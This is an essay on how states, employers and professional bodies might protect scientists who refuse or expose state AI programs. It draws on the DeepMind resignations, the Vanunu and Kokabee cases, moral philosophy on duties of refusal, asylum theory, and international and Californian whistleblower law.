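# International protection for scientists who refuse or expose state AI programs

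## What it costs scientists to refuse or expose a state program

International protection for scientists who refuse or expose state AI programs is a loose collection of laws, funds, visas and university placements. Other states and professional bodies can use these to reduce the harm a scientist suffers for refusing, usually by offering money to live on or somewhere else to live. Most of them were developed for refugees in general, or for people who worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and none was designed with AI in mind.

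The consequences vary widely. A research engineer in London gave up a salary. A technician in Israel served 18 years in prison, and a physicist who says he turned down military work in Iran spent more than five years in custody and lost a kidney to cancer.

### The terms

A state AI program is AI work that a government runs, commissions or directs for military, intelligence, policing or strategic purposes, even if a private firm does the work.

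Refusal means declining to join or continue work on a state AI program, and it doesn't require revealing anything about the program. Exposure, or whistleblowing, means revealing information about the program to an authority, an international body or the public. In practice, only a researcher, engineer, contractor or official with direct knowledge of the program can do that.

Scientists who refuse to work on a state program need different protection from those who expose one. Refusing work is legal in most countries, so a scientist who refuses mainly needs another income and perhaps a visa. A scientist who exposes a program has usually broken a secrecy law, and the home state can prosecute and seek extradition even if the scientist finds a new job. Retaliation is harder to prove after a refusal. Exposure leaves a newspaper story or an indictment, but a scientist who quietly turned down a post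 years ago may be unable to link that refusal to a later arrest.

Refuge here means safe, lawful residence in another country by any legal route, such as a work visa, a marriage or a university post. Asylum is protection that a state grants on its own territory to someone in danger at home. Refugee status is narrower and, under the 1951 Refugee Convention, covers people outside their home country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Being a scientist is not one of these grounds. Non-refoulement is the rule against returning people to a place where they face persecution or torture.

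The refugee definition covers only people outside their home country, so a government that stops its citizens from leaving, as China does with some AI researchers, keeps them from qualifying as refugees.

### Resigning from Google DeepMind

Scientists lose least by refusing when they can resign, find other work and go on living at home. Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori both left Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, in 2026 over the company's military contracts. Liguori's own project was to route power through electricity grids more efficiently and had no connection to weapons. It is hard to tell who works on a state program when the same general-purpose model can serve a power grid and an army.

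Turner, a research scientist, spent months trying to stop the deal from inside. In February the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, a rival AI company, to drop its contract limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and accept "all lawful use" instead. Turner (2026) explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the word "lawful" offered little reassurance, because lawmakers wrote the surveillance statutes without AI in mind. Turner drafted a 25-page alternative that required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to turn bulk data into files on people not already under investigation. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner never received an assessment.

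More than 600 employees, including Turner and Liguori, signed a letter asking Google to stay out of classified work, but in late April Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner considers that wording non-binding, and Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Hassabis has defended working with governments, arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can assume democratic values will win.

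Turner quit and was unemployed when the essay appeared, partly by choice. People who leave one top laboratory often receive a large bonus for joining another, but Turner sought no job with a competitor and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Turner therefore lost an income but kept a career. Finding other work is a weaker remedy, however, when most of the obvious employers have signed similar agreements with the Pentagon, as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and four other companies have.

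Liguori objected to the Pentagon contract and to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. Google has said its Nimbus work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working after the April news by combining sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on October 20.

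She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but not to sue her for breaking the lifelong non-disparagement agreement its employees sign. Resigning cost her a salary, and explaining publicly why she had resigned put her at risk of a lawsuit from one of the richest companies in the world, but she did it anyway. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), a Google executive told UK staff in early November that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. Google also promised easier terms for new hires.

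Few people left over the deal. When Turner wrote, the only other departure Turner knew of was that of René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, had covered a Google director's exit over the contracts in June. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left in October, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of BBC interviews. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared for their careers. Google responded that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Fear cannot be the whole explanation for why so few left, since Liguori herself saw value in staying to argue and did so for more than half a year before the April contract.

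### Exposing Israel's nuclear program

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site near Dimona, where he covertly took photographs before leaving the job in October 1985. The next year he gave them to *The Sunday Times* in London. Experts concluded from the photographs that Israel had produced enough plutonium for up to 150 nuclear weapons.

Agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, drugged and abducted him in Rome on September 30, 1986, five days before the story was published. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, as Hall (2026) recounts in *40 years later*, written for an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. He served the full term, the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement, according to Amnesty International UK.

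Israel did not want to seize Vanunu in Britain because it feared damaging its relations with Margaret Thatcher's government, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*. An agent posing as a tourist lured him to Rome instead. Being in Britain therefore protected him while he stayed there, even without a formal grant of asylum.

After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country, speaking to foreigners without permission, or going within 500 meters of an airport or border crossing. In 2010 he went back to prison for talking to foreigners and spent 11 weeks in solitary confinement, which led Amnesty International (2010) to name him a prisoner of conscience. He reported in July 2024 that the authorities had renewed every restriction for another year. In September 2026, Hall still described him as unable to leave the country.

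Norway, Sweden and Ireland all turned down Vanunu's asylum applications because they do not consider applications from people outside their territory. In 2017 Norway offered to let him live in Oslo with his Norwegian wife, but Israel refused to let him go. Israel's high court accepted that he still held dangerous secrets and wanted to reveal them. Vanunu denies having any left, and by then his knowledge of Dimona was more than 30 years old. Whoever is right, a country willing to take him in could not help while his own government kept him from leaving. Edward Snowden, the American contractor who exposed mass surveillance in 2013, has avoided trial in the United States by staying in Russia.

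### Declining military research in Iran

Vanunu had at least revealed something. Omid Kokabee says he went to prison for work he did not do.

Kokabee, an Iranian graduate student in laser physics at the University of Texas at Austin, flew home to see his family over the winter break. Officers arrested him at Tehran airport on January 30, 2011, as he was about to fly out. The state held him without trial for more than a year, according to the American Physical Society (APS), and then sentenced him to ten years. He was charged with "cooperating with a hostile government", according to Physics Today's *Iranian researcher says he was jailed* (2013). The case also involved "illegal funds", which were his student loans.

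Kokabee gave a different reason in letters from prison that *Nature* released in 2013. He wrote that Iranian institutions had kept inviting him onto military and intelligence projects since 2005. VOA quotes him listing a research center at Malek Ashtar University, a doctoral scholarship from the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran and proposals for the Defense Industries Organization. He declined them all, including an offer just before his arrest, according to the Committee of Concerned Scientists (2016), a group that campaigns for persecuted researchers. He also said he heard in prison that he could go free if he joined a military laboratory. He turned that down too, according to Physics Today's *Prisoner of conscience to get retrial in Iran* (2014).

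Kokabee's arrest, charge and sentence are well documented, but the evidence for the state's motive comes mostly from his own letters. No Iranian court convicted him of refusing a job, and a state suspicious of America might have arrested someone studying in Texas anyway. An offer to release him in return for military work would be close to decisive evidence, but the report of that offer also comes from Kokabee. Organizations that took up the case found him credible. Amnesty International USA described him as a prisoner held solely for refusing military work and on spurious charges, and the APS gave him its Andrei Sakharov Prize for that refusal. His account is probably right, but an asylum officer with only the court papers would have had trouble seeing that.

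He developed kidney disease in prison, and the authorities never granted the hospital stay he needed. A judge added 91 days to his sentence because he had taught languages, science and mathematics to other inmates. In April 2016 doctors found advanced kidney cancer and removed his right kidney, the Committee of Concerned Scientists reports. He got medical leave in May and parole at the end of August. By then, more than 30 Nobel laureates had signed a letter on his behalf, Catanzaro (2016) reported in *Nature*. Iran executed another physicist, Shahram Amiri, that August after accusing him of espionage.

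Kokabee was safe in Texas a few weeks before his arrest, so he needed a reason not to return to Iran rather than help leaving it. Before January 2011, he had turned down offers for about five years with no reported penalty, which left him with little evidence of a threat to show anyone who asked what he feared.

### Why weapons programs supply most of the evidence

Turner and Liguori left a company, and the cases of Vanunu and Kokabee involved nuclear and military research. None of these people fled a state AI program. Few insiders are publicly known to have escaped abroad from one, so anyone studying how protection works has to reason from cases in older fields.

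One reason is that nuclear programs have had some eighty years to produce defectors, trials and memoirs, whereas the Pentagon's classified agreements with the big AI companies date from 2026. Another is that the engineers who build a model may not know how the military uses it. Turner guesses that Google's models run for the military on isolated government servers, where the company can't see them, and Kirsch also thinks Google has little insight into how the Pentagon deploys them. If so, the engineers can refuse to keep building a model but have little to expose. Officials and contractors with security clearances do have something to expose, and their legal position is much closer to Vanunu's than to Liguori's.

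Known cases come disproportionately from countries where scientists could speak out at all, so they probably understate the consequences elsewhere. In *Protected Speech*, written for the Brookings Institution just after Vanunu's release, Levi (2004) argued that a Vanunu in a North Korean, Iranian or Syrian weapons program would never have had the chance to speak. Such states watch their scientists closely, and those who talk may endanger their families as well as themselves. Levi's confidence that scientists in open countries such as Germany, Canada or Israel would come forward looks too optimistic given how Israel punished Vanunu, but his point about closed states holds.

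Weapons programs also left a better record because other governments wanted what the insiders knew. Inspectors can miss a chemical or biological program in its early stages, and much of the equipment has civilian uses, so before the Iraq war the UN Security Council demanded access to Iraqi scientists. This problem is probably worse for AI, since a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a translation tool or a targeting system. The comparison is weaker on law, because treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright. A chemist who exposed a secret program could therefore point to a rule that the government had broken, while an engineer who objects to "any lawful government purpose" is objecting to something that the government says is legal.

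Frank Barnaby, a nuclear expert, had helped *The Sunday Times* check Vanunu's information. While Vanunu was still on trial, Barnaby asked in *Scientists, Whistle-Blowers and the Vanunu Affair* whether the world's scientists should help whistleblowers who are tried for breaking their country's secrecy laws. Kokabee's colleagues later supported him with letters and a prize, but he stayed in prison for years. Turner could bear the consequences personally, but Vanunu and Kokabee lost much of their adult lives or their health. It is hard to argue that a profession or a foreign government may rely on such sacrifices while contributing nothing itself.

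## Whether the duty passes to institutions when refusal costs too much

A person who can cheaply prevent a serious harm usually has a duty to do so. If preventing it would mean prison, most people would say that the duty lapses, or at least that nobody could blame the person for failing in it. But the people in danger are then no safer than before. One argument for international protection starts from that gap and has four steps:

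1. People whom a state AI program wrongly endangers have a claim to protection from it.
2. A scientist may be able to help protect them by refusing the work or exposing it, but nobody can require that scientist to accept ruin.
3. The scientist's excuse does not cancel the claim of the people in danger.
4. Anyone able to lower the cost of refusal or exposure therefore acquires a duty to lower it.

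The reasoning is mostly convincing. Its weakness is the phrase "anyone able", which gives no particular government a reason to issue a particular visa.

### Which programs create a claim

Suppose a government trains a model to pick out members of a religious minority for detention. Those people plainly have a claim against the government, but the argument also depends on their having a claim on strangers. In *Mediating Duties* (1988), the philosopher Henry Shue gives a reason to think they do. He points out that every human right takes effort and resources to guarantee. Even a right to be left alone requires a community, usually a state, to protect individuals from one another. When the state is the attacker, protection has to come from somewhere else.

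Cécile Fabre, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in a book on the ethics of espionage that people owe protection "to all human beings wherever they reside in the world". Gartin (2023) quotes the line in a review for the CIA's in-house journal.

States also run AI programs that wrong nobody, such as software to intercept missiles, and may have good reasons to keep the details secret. According to a review in *Mind*, Fabre derives a political community's right to secrecy from its members' rights to security and democratic agency in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022). But she thinks disclosure can be justified, even if it amounts to treason, when it is a necessary and proportionate way to stop serious violations of basic rights. Westeren, in *Against Treason*, is more protective of the state and argues for a duty not to commit treason against any state that meets minimal requirements of justice,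 whatever the secret. But Westeren calls treason presumptively wrong, so a grave enough reason could still outweigh the duty.

Legitimate secrecy is a serious objection to protecting people who expose programs, but a weak one to protecting people who refuse to work on them. An engineer who turns down a job at a missile-defense laboratory reveals nothing, and the state loses one worker. A fund or foreign university can therefore help someone who refused without deciding whether the program was unjust, but it needs to decide whether a leak was justified before helping the person who leaked the program's files.

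In *The Prevention of Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan proposes a court that would make that kind of judgment for soldiers by ruling, while a war is still going on, on whether it is unjust. Soldiers who doubt their war usually defer to the government because they assume it knows more than they do. The court would not punish anyone. Judges would give public reasons and recuse themselves from cases involving their own countries, and soldiers could see from a close vote how uncertain the question was. The court would gain authority gradually if its rulings kept matching the consensus that forms after wars end.

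McMahan expects that once the panel had ruled, soldiers could no longer plead ignorance so easily, and that international pressure might lead the state to treat dissenters more leniently. A similar panel for AI programs would likewise make it harder for scientists who stay to plead ignorance, and might give those who leave less reason to fear punishment.

The panel would have difficulty getting evidence. McMahan argues that the important facts about a war are often impossible to hide, such as that the fighting is in a distant country that poses no military threat, but a government can hide nearly everything about a classified AI program. The panel would depend on leaks from the same people who were waiting for its ruling before they dared to leak. It could do more about programs with public contracts, such as the one covered by Google's agreement with the Pentagon, where the disputed wording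 is already known.

### How much one scientist has to bear

Fabre thinks everyone has a standing duty to help prevent serious rights violations, unless doing so would cause them too much hardship. The *Mind* review explains that the amount of hardship a person must accept rises with their responsibility for the wrong. The designer of a system that selects people for detention would therefore have to accept more hardship than the technician who keeps its servers running.

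No formula determines how much the duty can demand. It can require most AI researchers to forgo a bonus, but no plausible limit would extend to Mordechai Vanunu's 18 years in prison. Cases in between are harder. *Integrity and Selective Conscientious Objection* describes Malcolm Kendall-Smith, a British air force officer who disobeyed orders to deploy to Iraq. In 2006 a court martial sentenced him to eight months in jail and a dishonorable discharge, and the judge advocate accused him of "amazing arrogance". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a duty to stay out of an unjust war requires accepting eight months in jail.

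One refusal may also protect nobody, because the laboratory can hire someone else, and it is hard to ask a scientist to accept even a modest loss for no result. McMahan's answer for soldiers is that a government may decide against starting an unjust war if it expects many of them to resist. The same reasoning favors support that scientists can count on in advance over a rescue improvised for one famous case, because only support arranged in advance gives a government reason to expect more refusals.

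McMahan also warns that states could replace soldiers, who have consciences, with robots. If they do, there will be fewer people on the battlefield who can refuse, and the choices of those who build the machines will matter more.

Some philosophers doubt that individuals have a duty to blow the whistle. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that organizations demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and that some whistleblowers go to prison. Boot asks whether whistleblowing is therefore supererogatory, meaning good but beyond the call of duty. Ceva and Bocchiola, in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but isn't a duty. If scientists never had this duty, it seems that institutions can't inherit it when scientists decide not to act.

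Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola still treat whistleblowing as a duty, but an institutional one that is part of ordinary public accountability. Their related article, *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, describes it as part of the responsibility officeholders share for examining and correcting their own institution. So on their account the duty did not begin with a lone dissenter. This account fits an official in a ministry with a working inspector general much better than it fits a physicist in Iran, where the people who run the institution have no interest in correcting it.

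The objection is also weaker against refusal than against exposure. Exposing a program is a kind of rescue, and rescue can be optional when it is dangerous. Refusing to build the detention model is declining to do wrong, which people owe one another even when they suffer for it. Someone who builds it under threat of prison has a good excuse, as McMahan says of many soldiers in unjust wars, but they need an excuse only because they had a duty to refuse. Imiola, responding to McMahan in *Boston Review*, rightly says that nobody should need a special right to do what morality requires, but such a right would still have kept Kendall-Smith out of jail.

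It is misleading to say that the scientist's duty passes to institutions, because theirs is a different duty. A foreign government could not have turned down Omid Kokabee's military job offers for him. Its duty would have been to make his refusal bearable. That duty rests on the claim of the people in danger, so it would exist even if refusing had always been admirable but never required.

Institutions' duty to help may also rest on what others owe the scientist. The philosopher Victor Tadros, whom the *Mind* review quotes, argues that wrongdoing blights the wrongdoer's life and that we owe it to people to remove the temptation. Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, agrees that avoiding wrongdoing is an important part of a person's wellbeing. A visa that lets an engineer leave a detention program would then be owed to the engineer as well as to the detainees. The *Mind* review applies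 the idea to people's duties toward their own associates, so the argument supports help from colleagues and fellow citizens better than help from a foreign government.

### A worked example

Nobody can measure these costs precisely, but invented numbers show how support affects the duty. Suppose morality requires a scientist to refuse only if the cost of refusing, minus the support that others provide, is less than 4:

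cost − support < 4

Refusing would place a burden of 10 on this scientist, which is well above the limit, so without support the scientist has an excuse. If a legal fund, a new employer and a foreign government together reduce the burden by 7, the remaining 3 is within the limit and the scientist has to refuse, even though the program and the danger have not changed.

Partial support may leave a scientist excused from refusing. If refusal has a cost of 10 and the scientist's limit is 4, support of 5 leaves a cost of 5, so the scientist is still excused even though the donors have spent their money. Support has to exceed 6 before it creates a duty. Less support would be needed for someone more responsible for the program. If a chief designer's limit were 8, for example, any support above 2 would be enough.

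Mieth, a political philosopher, makes the same point in general terms, arguing that the strength of an individual's duties depends partly on existing institutions, including how much they make a person sacrifice to comply. A protection fund therefore takes away excuses. Before the fund existed, an engineer who wanted to keep both a lucrative job and a clear conscience could honestly say that leaving was too dangerous. The engineer may resent losing that defense, but that is a poor reason not to set up the fund.

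The reliability of an offer matters as much as its generosity. If the scientist sees only an even chance that the promised 7 will arrive, the offer is worth about 3.5, so the scientist still faces an expected loss of 6.5 and has a sound excuse. Even that average overstates the offer's value, because a scientist whom the donors let down bears the full loss of 10.

Measures against fraud can also undo the effect of support. McMahan worries that soldiers might fake moral scruples to avoid combat. To deter them, he suggests that even genuine objectors might have to do community service or repay some of their wages from training. If a similar penalty raised a scientist's total cost from 10 to 12, support of 7 would leave a cost of 5, and the scientist would have an excuse again.

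A fund could instead examine claims more closely, but it would have to decide what to examine. Brownlee, another respondent in *Boston Review*, points out that if soldiers had a right to object, assessors would mainly ask whether an objector was sincere, not whether the objection was right. Sincerity is probably enough for quiet refusal, since a mistaken refuser does little damage, but not for exposure, because a sincere person can still publish secrets that get people killed.

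### What money cannot offset

The example assumes that money can offset every burden on the scientist. Suppose instead that the 10 consists of 3 for lost income, 2 for a damaged career and 5 for a likely prison sentence. Money and a new job can offset at most 5, so at least 5 remains and the scientist still has an excuse, even if a donor offers support worth 70.

Harm to relatives is worse in one respect than harm to the scientist, because the relatives didn't choose it. If the state has a scientist's sister fired or arrested, a stipend paid to the scientist does nothing for her. The scientist also has obligations to her, and those alone could make it wrong to expose the program, even if the scientist would gladly accept the personal risk.

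Prison and reprisals can only be prevented, usually by getting people out of reach in time. *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer* (Dudai, 2023) explains Fabre's view that states which use informants owe them a duty of care, including getting them and their dependents out of enemy territory. Oleg Gordievsky was a KGB officer who secretly worked for British intelligence, and Britain smuggled him out of the Soviet Union and gave him citizenship. Dudai contrasts him with Palestinians suspected of informing for Israel, thousands of whom live in danger in the West Bank and Gaza without enough Israeli protection.

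Dudai attributes the difference largely to scale, because a state that recruits informers in bulk can't look after them all. By that reasoning, states should be able to protect AI insiders, since few people have both inside knowledge and the will to act on it. But Gordievsky was also extremely useful to Britain. Most scientists who quietly refuse have nothing comparable to offer, and being few won't help them if no government is interested in them.

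In *Reply to Critics*, Fabre (2023) concedes to Dudai that recruitment on a scale that does such harm can't be justified. She adds that rules alone will not protect informants. It is easy to forbid recruiters to use sexual blackmail, but much harder for them to tell whether a potential informant understands the risks and the toll on family life. A journalist or campaign group that encourages an engineer to leak takes on some of the same responsibility, but usually cannot get the engineer's family across a border.

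### Who owes the support

People whom a program endangers still have a claim to protection when the scientists working on it can't protect them, just as a drowning swimmer still has a claim to rescue when the nearest person on the beach can't swim. Their claim would be empty only if nobody else could help, and governments, companies and universities often can.

In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political theorist David Miller considers who must act to relieve suffering. In a passage Brooks quotes, he calls it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, and he says we must hold some person or body responsible for doing so. According to Dzah, Miller gives equal weight in a 2007 book to six grounds for choosing who that should be. Three are forms of responsibility: having caused the harm, being morally to blame for it, and being answerable for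 the results of one's choices even without blame. The others are capacity to help, ties of community with the victims, and having benefited.

Fault, capacity and benefit separate the main candidates most clearly.

| Candidate | Fault | Capacity to help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | High: it runs the program and punishes the scientist | High: it can drop charges and return passports | Gains from the program and loses from refusal |
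| Other states | Usually low, unless they supplied the program or recruited the insider | High for residence and work, low for a scientist already in prison | Gain safety and sometimes intelligence |
| Employers | High if they took the contract or retaliated | High for pay and transfers, none over prosecution | Gain from the contract |
| The profession | Low to moderate: it trains the staff | Moderate: jobs, money and expert testimony | Gains public trust |
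| International bodies | Low | Low without the consent of states | Little of their own |

The home state is the obvious first choice because it could quickly end the threat to the scientist, but it is also making that threat. Thom Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under Miller's theory a state may cause suffering abroad and still escape responsibility for relieving it. He adds that no international mechanism ensures that the responsible states help, or holds the guilty ones to account. Protection for scientists would have the same flaw, because a government that drove its researchers out would keep its program while another country paid their living costs.

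The duty could pass next to other states. Stephanie Collins, a philosopher who studies the duties of groups, argues in *Distributing States' Duties* that a state can bear moral duties, such as admitting asylum seekers, because it has clear membership rules, a procedure for making decisions, and the ability to act on them. A country that the program threatens also benefits whenever a scientist leaves the program, but that benefit is an unreliable basis for deciding whom to help. Defense officials notice a stolen file and may feel indebted to whoever brought it, but they will probably never hear about a refusal that delayed a program by three months. If gratitude decides who gets help, most scientists who refuse quietly will get none, so their case has to rest on the other country's capacity to help.

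AI researchers usually choose their jobs, which affects what their employers owe them. McMahan's *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers* describes a worry that people who enlist commit themselves to becoming weapons under the control of others whose purposes they can't reliably predict. A researcher who joins a weapons laboratory knowing what it does takes a similar risk, and has a weaker claim to compensation when it goes badly. But a volunteer's refusal also does less harm to others because, as another contributor to Boston Review observes, it doesn't shift the burden of service onto fellow citizens as a conscript's does.

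The gamble argument fails when the employer changes the job. Sofia Liguori was working on electricity grids at Google DeepMind when Google signed its Pentagon contract. A company that takes on military work after hiring people for something else has created the conflict and should at least offer a transfer or severance pay.

It is hard to assign the duty to the profession because AI researchers as a whole have no way to make decisions. Stephanie Collins argues that only organized groups can have duties. Members of looser groups have duties to coordinate, which means responding to one another as well as to the emergency, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Group Duties* explains. Igneski, in *Collective Duties of Beneficence*, instead thinks that an unorganized group can have a duty as a group if it can prevent a harm and its members know, or should know, that it can. In practice, both theories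 imply that researchers who can see a colleague in danger ought to form or join an organization that can hold money, hire a lawyer and write to an asylum officer. The American Physical Society, which campaigned for Kokabee, shows that such a body can exist, though its prize did not get him out of prison.

International bodies are the least able to protect these scientists because their authority comes from the states they would need to restrain. McMahan notes that the International Court of Justice has jurisdiction only over states that consent, and that the United States, Russia, China and India had declined to join the International Criminal Court. A new institution may also go unused. The International Court of Justice's special chamber for environmental cases, set up in 1993, had never heard a case when the court dissolved it in 2006. McMahan would start his own proposed court unofficially,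 with respected experts and no state approval. That could work for giving advice, but an unofficial panel can't issue residence permits.

Refusal can harm a scientist in different ways, so it makes more sense to divide the duty among institutions than to assign it to one. An employer can replace lost wages. A professional society can vouch for the scientist's account and help find a new post. Only a state can grant legal residence, and usually only the home state can prevent a prosecution.

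Every institution that could take on the duty may fail to meet it. An essay on the American history site Bunk describes how asylum in the United States has nearly been erased. After the Second World War, there was a consensus that some people needed relief so badly that domestic law should not limit it, but that consensus has not held. If a state can abandon a duty it once accepted in law, a moral duty toward a few engineers seems easy to abandon too.

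An institution that fails to protect scientists still has a duty to do so, but its failure affects what anyone can demand of them. In the worked example, support that never arrives counts as zero, so the scientist is still excused for not refusing. Governments that offer no protection therefore can't easily blame foreign researchers for staying in their jobs. When one institution fails, the others also have more to do, but only within limits. A small country that has already taken in many refugees may reasonably say that it has done enough. Since every institution can wait for another to act first, the most defensible duty is to agree in advance on who will provide what.

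### Whether scientists should come before other refugees

Places for refugees are scarce, and a program for scientists could look like a privilege for people who are already fortunate. Whether that objection is right depends partly on what asylum is for.

Matthew Price, a legal scholar, defends a political account of asylum. He argues in *Promoting Political Values through Asylum* (Price 2010) that asylum is distinctive because it condemns the persecuting state. He calls other kinds of refugee aid "palliative" because they deal only with urgent needs. The same book's chapter *What is "Persecution"?* describes asylum as both protecting the refugee and chastising the government responsible. Price would therefore reserve asylum for persecuted people.

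Supporters of a need-based account object that limiting asylum to the persecuted draws a morally arbitrary line between people who need protection equally, as Price reports in an earlier article, *Persecution Complex* (2006). Someone fleeing a civil war may be as likely to die as someone fleeing the secret police. In *Should she be granted asylum?*, Nogradi (2016) examines whether any normative theory can justify the law's preference for persecuted people.

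The political account favors a scientist whom a state has jailed for refusing to build a surveillance system. By admitting the scientist, another country condemns the state's abuse of power, which it would not do by sending material aid. But the scientist gets no priority over a journalist or trade unionist jailed by the same state, because it has abused its power over them too. A scientist who refused quietly and then couldn't find work has a weaker claim, since there may be no persecution to condemn.

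Ranking people by need would usually put scientists further back in the queue. Pine and McGuirk (2020) point out that only people with substantial resources can get the passports, visas and plane tickets that spare them a dangerous journey, and that money and connections also secure attentive lawyers and endorsements. Many AI researchers speak English and have savings and former colleagues abroad. Researchers in real danger may still need help urgently, but few are worse off than a family in a refugee camp.

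The two accounts also differ on what refuge should include. *An important new book about refugeehood* (Bertram, 2020) explains that the political theorist David Owen distinguishes a political picture of refugees from a humanitarian one. In the political picture, protection means restoring membership of a political community, whether by safe return, membership in the country of asylum or resettlement elsewhere. *Reimagining Refugee Protection*, in The New Rambler, says the humanitarian picture may require only that someone meet the refugee's basic needs. For a scientist deciding whether to refuse, a bed and a meal allowance would barely reduce the burden of losing a country and a career, whereas permanent residence with the right to work might bring it below the limit.

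Unlike helping most other refugees, helping these scientists may also protect third parties, because a credible offer of refuge makes it easier for the next insider to refuse or expose a dangerous program. That is a good reason to spend money on them, but it doesn't justify giving them places meant for others. Suppose a country admits 100 refugees a year and sets aside five of those places for AI scientists. Five other people would then stay in danger so that scientists could refuse more safely. Those five did not build the program and are in no position to bear this burden. If governments want scientists to refuse, they should create extra places and fund them separately.

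## Legal and financial support for scientists who stay at home

A scientist who can refuse without emigrating can keep their home and live in their own language, and doesn't add to the queue for asylum. Staying is only realistic if the law stops an employer or government from punishing the refusal, or if someone offers other work that pays enough to live on. International bodies have recognized a right to refuse, though mostly in documents that a scientist can't enforce. In the 1990s, Western governments funded other work for scientists in Russia on a large scale. This seems to have helped, but it depended on the Russian government's agreement.

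### A right to withdraw on grounds of conscience

The clearest version of the right is in UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which the member states of the UN's science and education agency adopted in November 2017. Where projects undermine human welfare, dignity and human rights, or are "dual use", meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes, researchers have "the right to withdraw from those projects if their conscience so dictates". They also have a right and a responsibility to report their concerns, and whoever employs, funds or governs them should protect them from retribution.

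The Recommendation therefore supports both refusal and exposure. It applies to researchers regardless of their employer's legal status or the purpose of the research, so military laboratories get no general exemption. It also covers technicians, which would include Mordechai Vanunu. Since almost any capable AI model is dual use, a researcher could invoke the right to withdraw without proving that a project violates anyone's rights. The 1974 text it replaced allowed withdrawal only "in the last resort".

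UNESCO allows governments and employers to depart from these rights if they specify the exceptions "as explicitly and narrowly as possible". A defense ministry would probably claim that an exception for classified research meets that condition.

A bigger weakness is that the Recommendation isn't law. The organizers of the UN's 2022 year of basic sciences, IYBSSD2022, say it should inspire states "without having the status of law". In it, UNESCO sets out what governments "should" do and asks them to report on their progress, but can't penalize a government that does nothing. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

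The right has a firmer basis in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty that requires the states that joined it to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". *General comment No. 25* (2020), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, interprets that freedom as including the right to question the ethics of a project and to withdraw from it on grounds of conscience. This interpretation is not legally binding, but the Global Campus of Human Rights calls it "authoritative guidance", and a lawyer could cite it in court or in support of an asylum claim.

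The Covenant lets states limit this freedom only if the limit has a basis in law, promotes "the general welfare in a democratic society" and is the least restrictive measure that would achieve its aim. It doesn't list national security separately, though a government would surely argue that the general welfare includes it. Under these conditions, a state could probably forbid a departing scientist to take secret files. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule that the scientist must stay, because it could usually hire someone else. The Covenant is therefore more useful to scientists who refuse to work on state AI programs than to those who expose them.

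Even so, the Covenant is hard to use against a hostile government. Iran had been a party to it for more than 35 years when it arrested Omid Kokabee. The committee published its general comment only after his release, and until then it had essentially ignored the clause on scientific freedom, according to *The origin and contested meaning of freedom*. An optional protocol lets individuals complain to the committee, but Iran, China, Russia and Israel have not joined it. The United States never ratified the Covenant.

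Employers could do more with these texts than courts have. A university or AI company that copied UNESCO's sentence into its employment contracts would turn a recommendation into a promise its staff could enforce. UNESCO also asks states to let unions and learned societies support researchers' justified claims, so a professional body could negotiate such a clause for all its members. This kind of contract would have helped Sofia Liguori at Google DeepMind, but not Kokabee, whose problem was with the state.

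### AI whistleblower laws and the exceptions for national security

National laws are easier to enforce, but they mostly cover scientists who expose a program rather than those who refuse to work on one. American law has traditionally protected private employees who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, so it does little for someone who knows of a danger that no law forbids. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

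California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some warnings of this kind. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee of a regulated company who reports a breach of SB 53 itself. For reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear exactly who belongs to that group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

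The danger must also meet a threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, according to the statute on FindLaw, but the law does not protect them if they go to a newspaper. The law also applies only to employment contracts under California law, so it would presumably not have covered Liguori in London.

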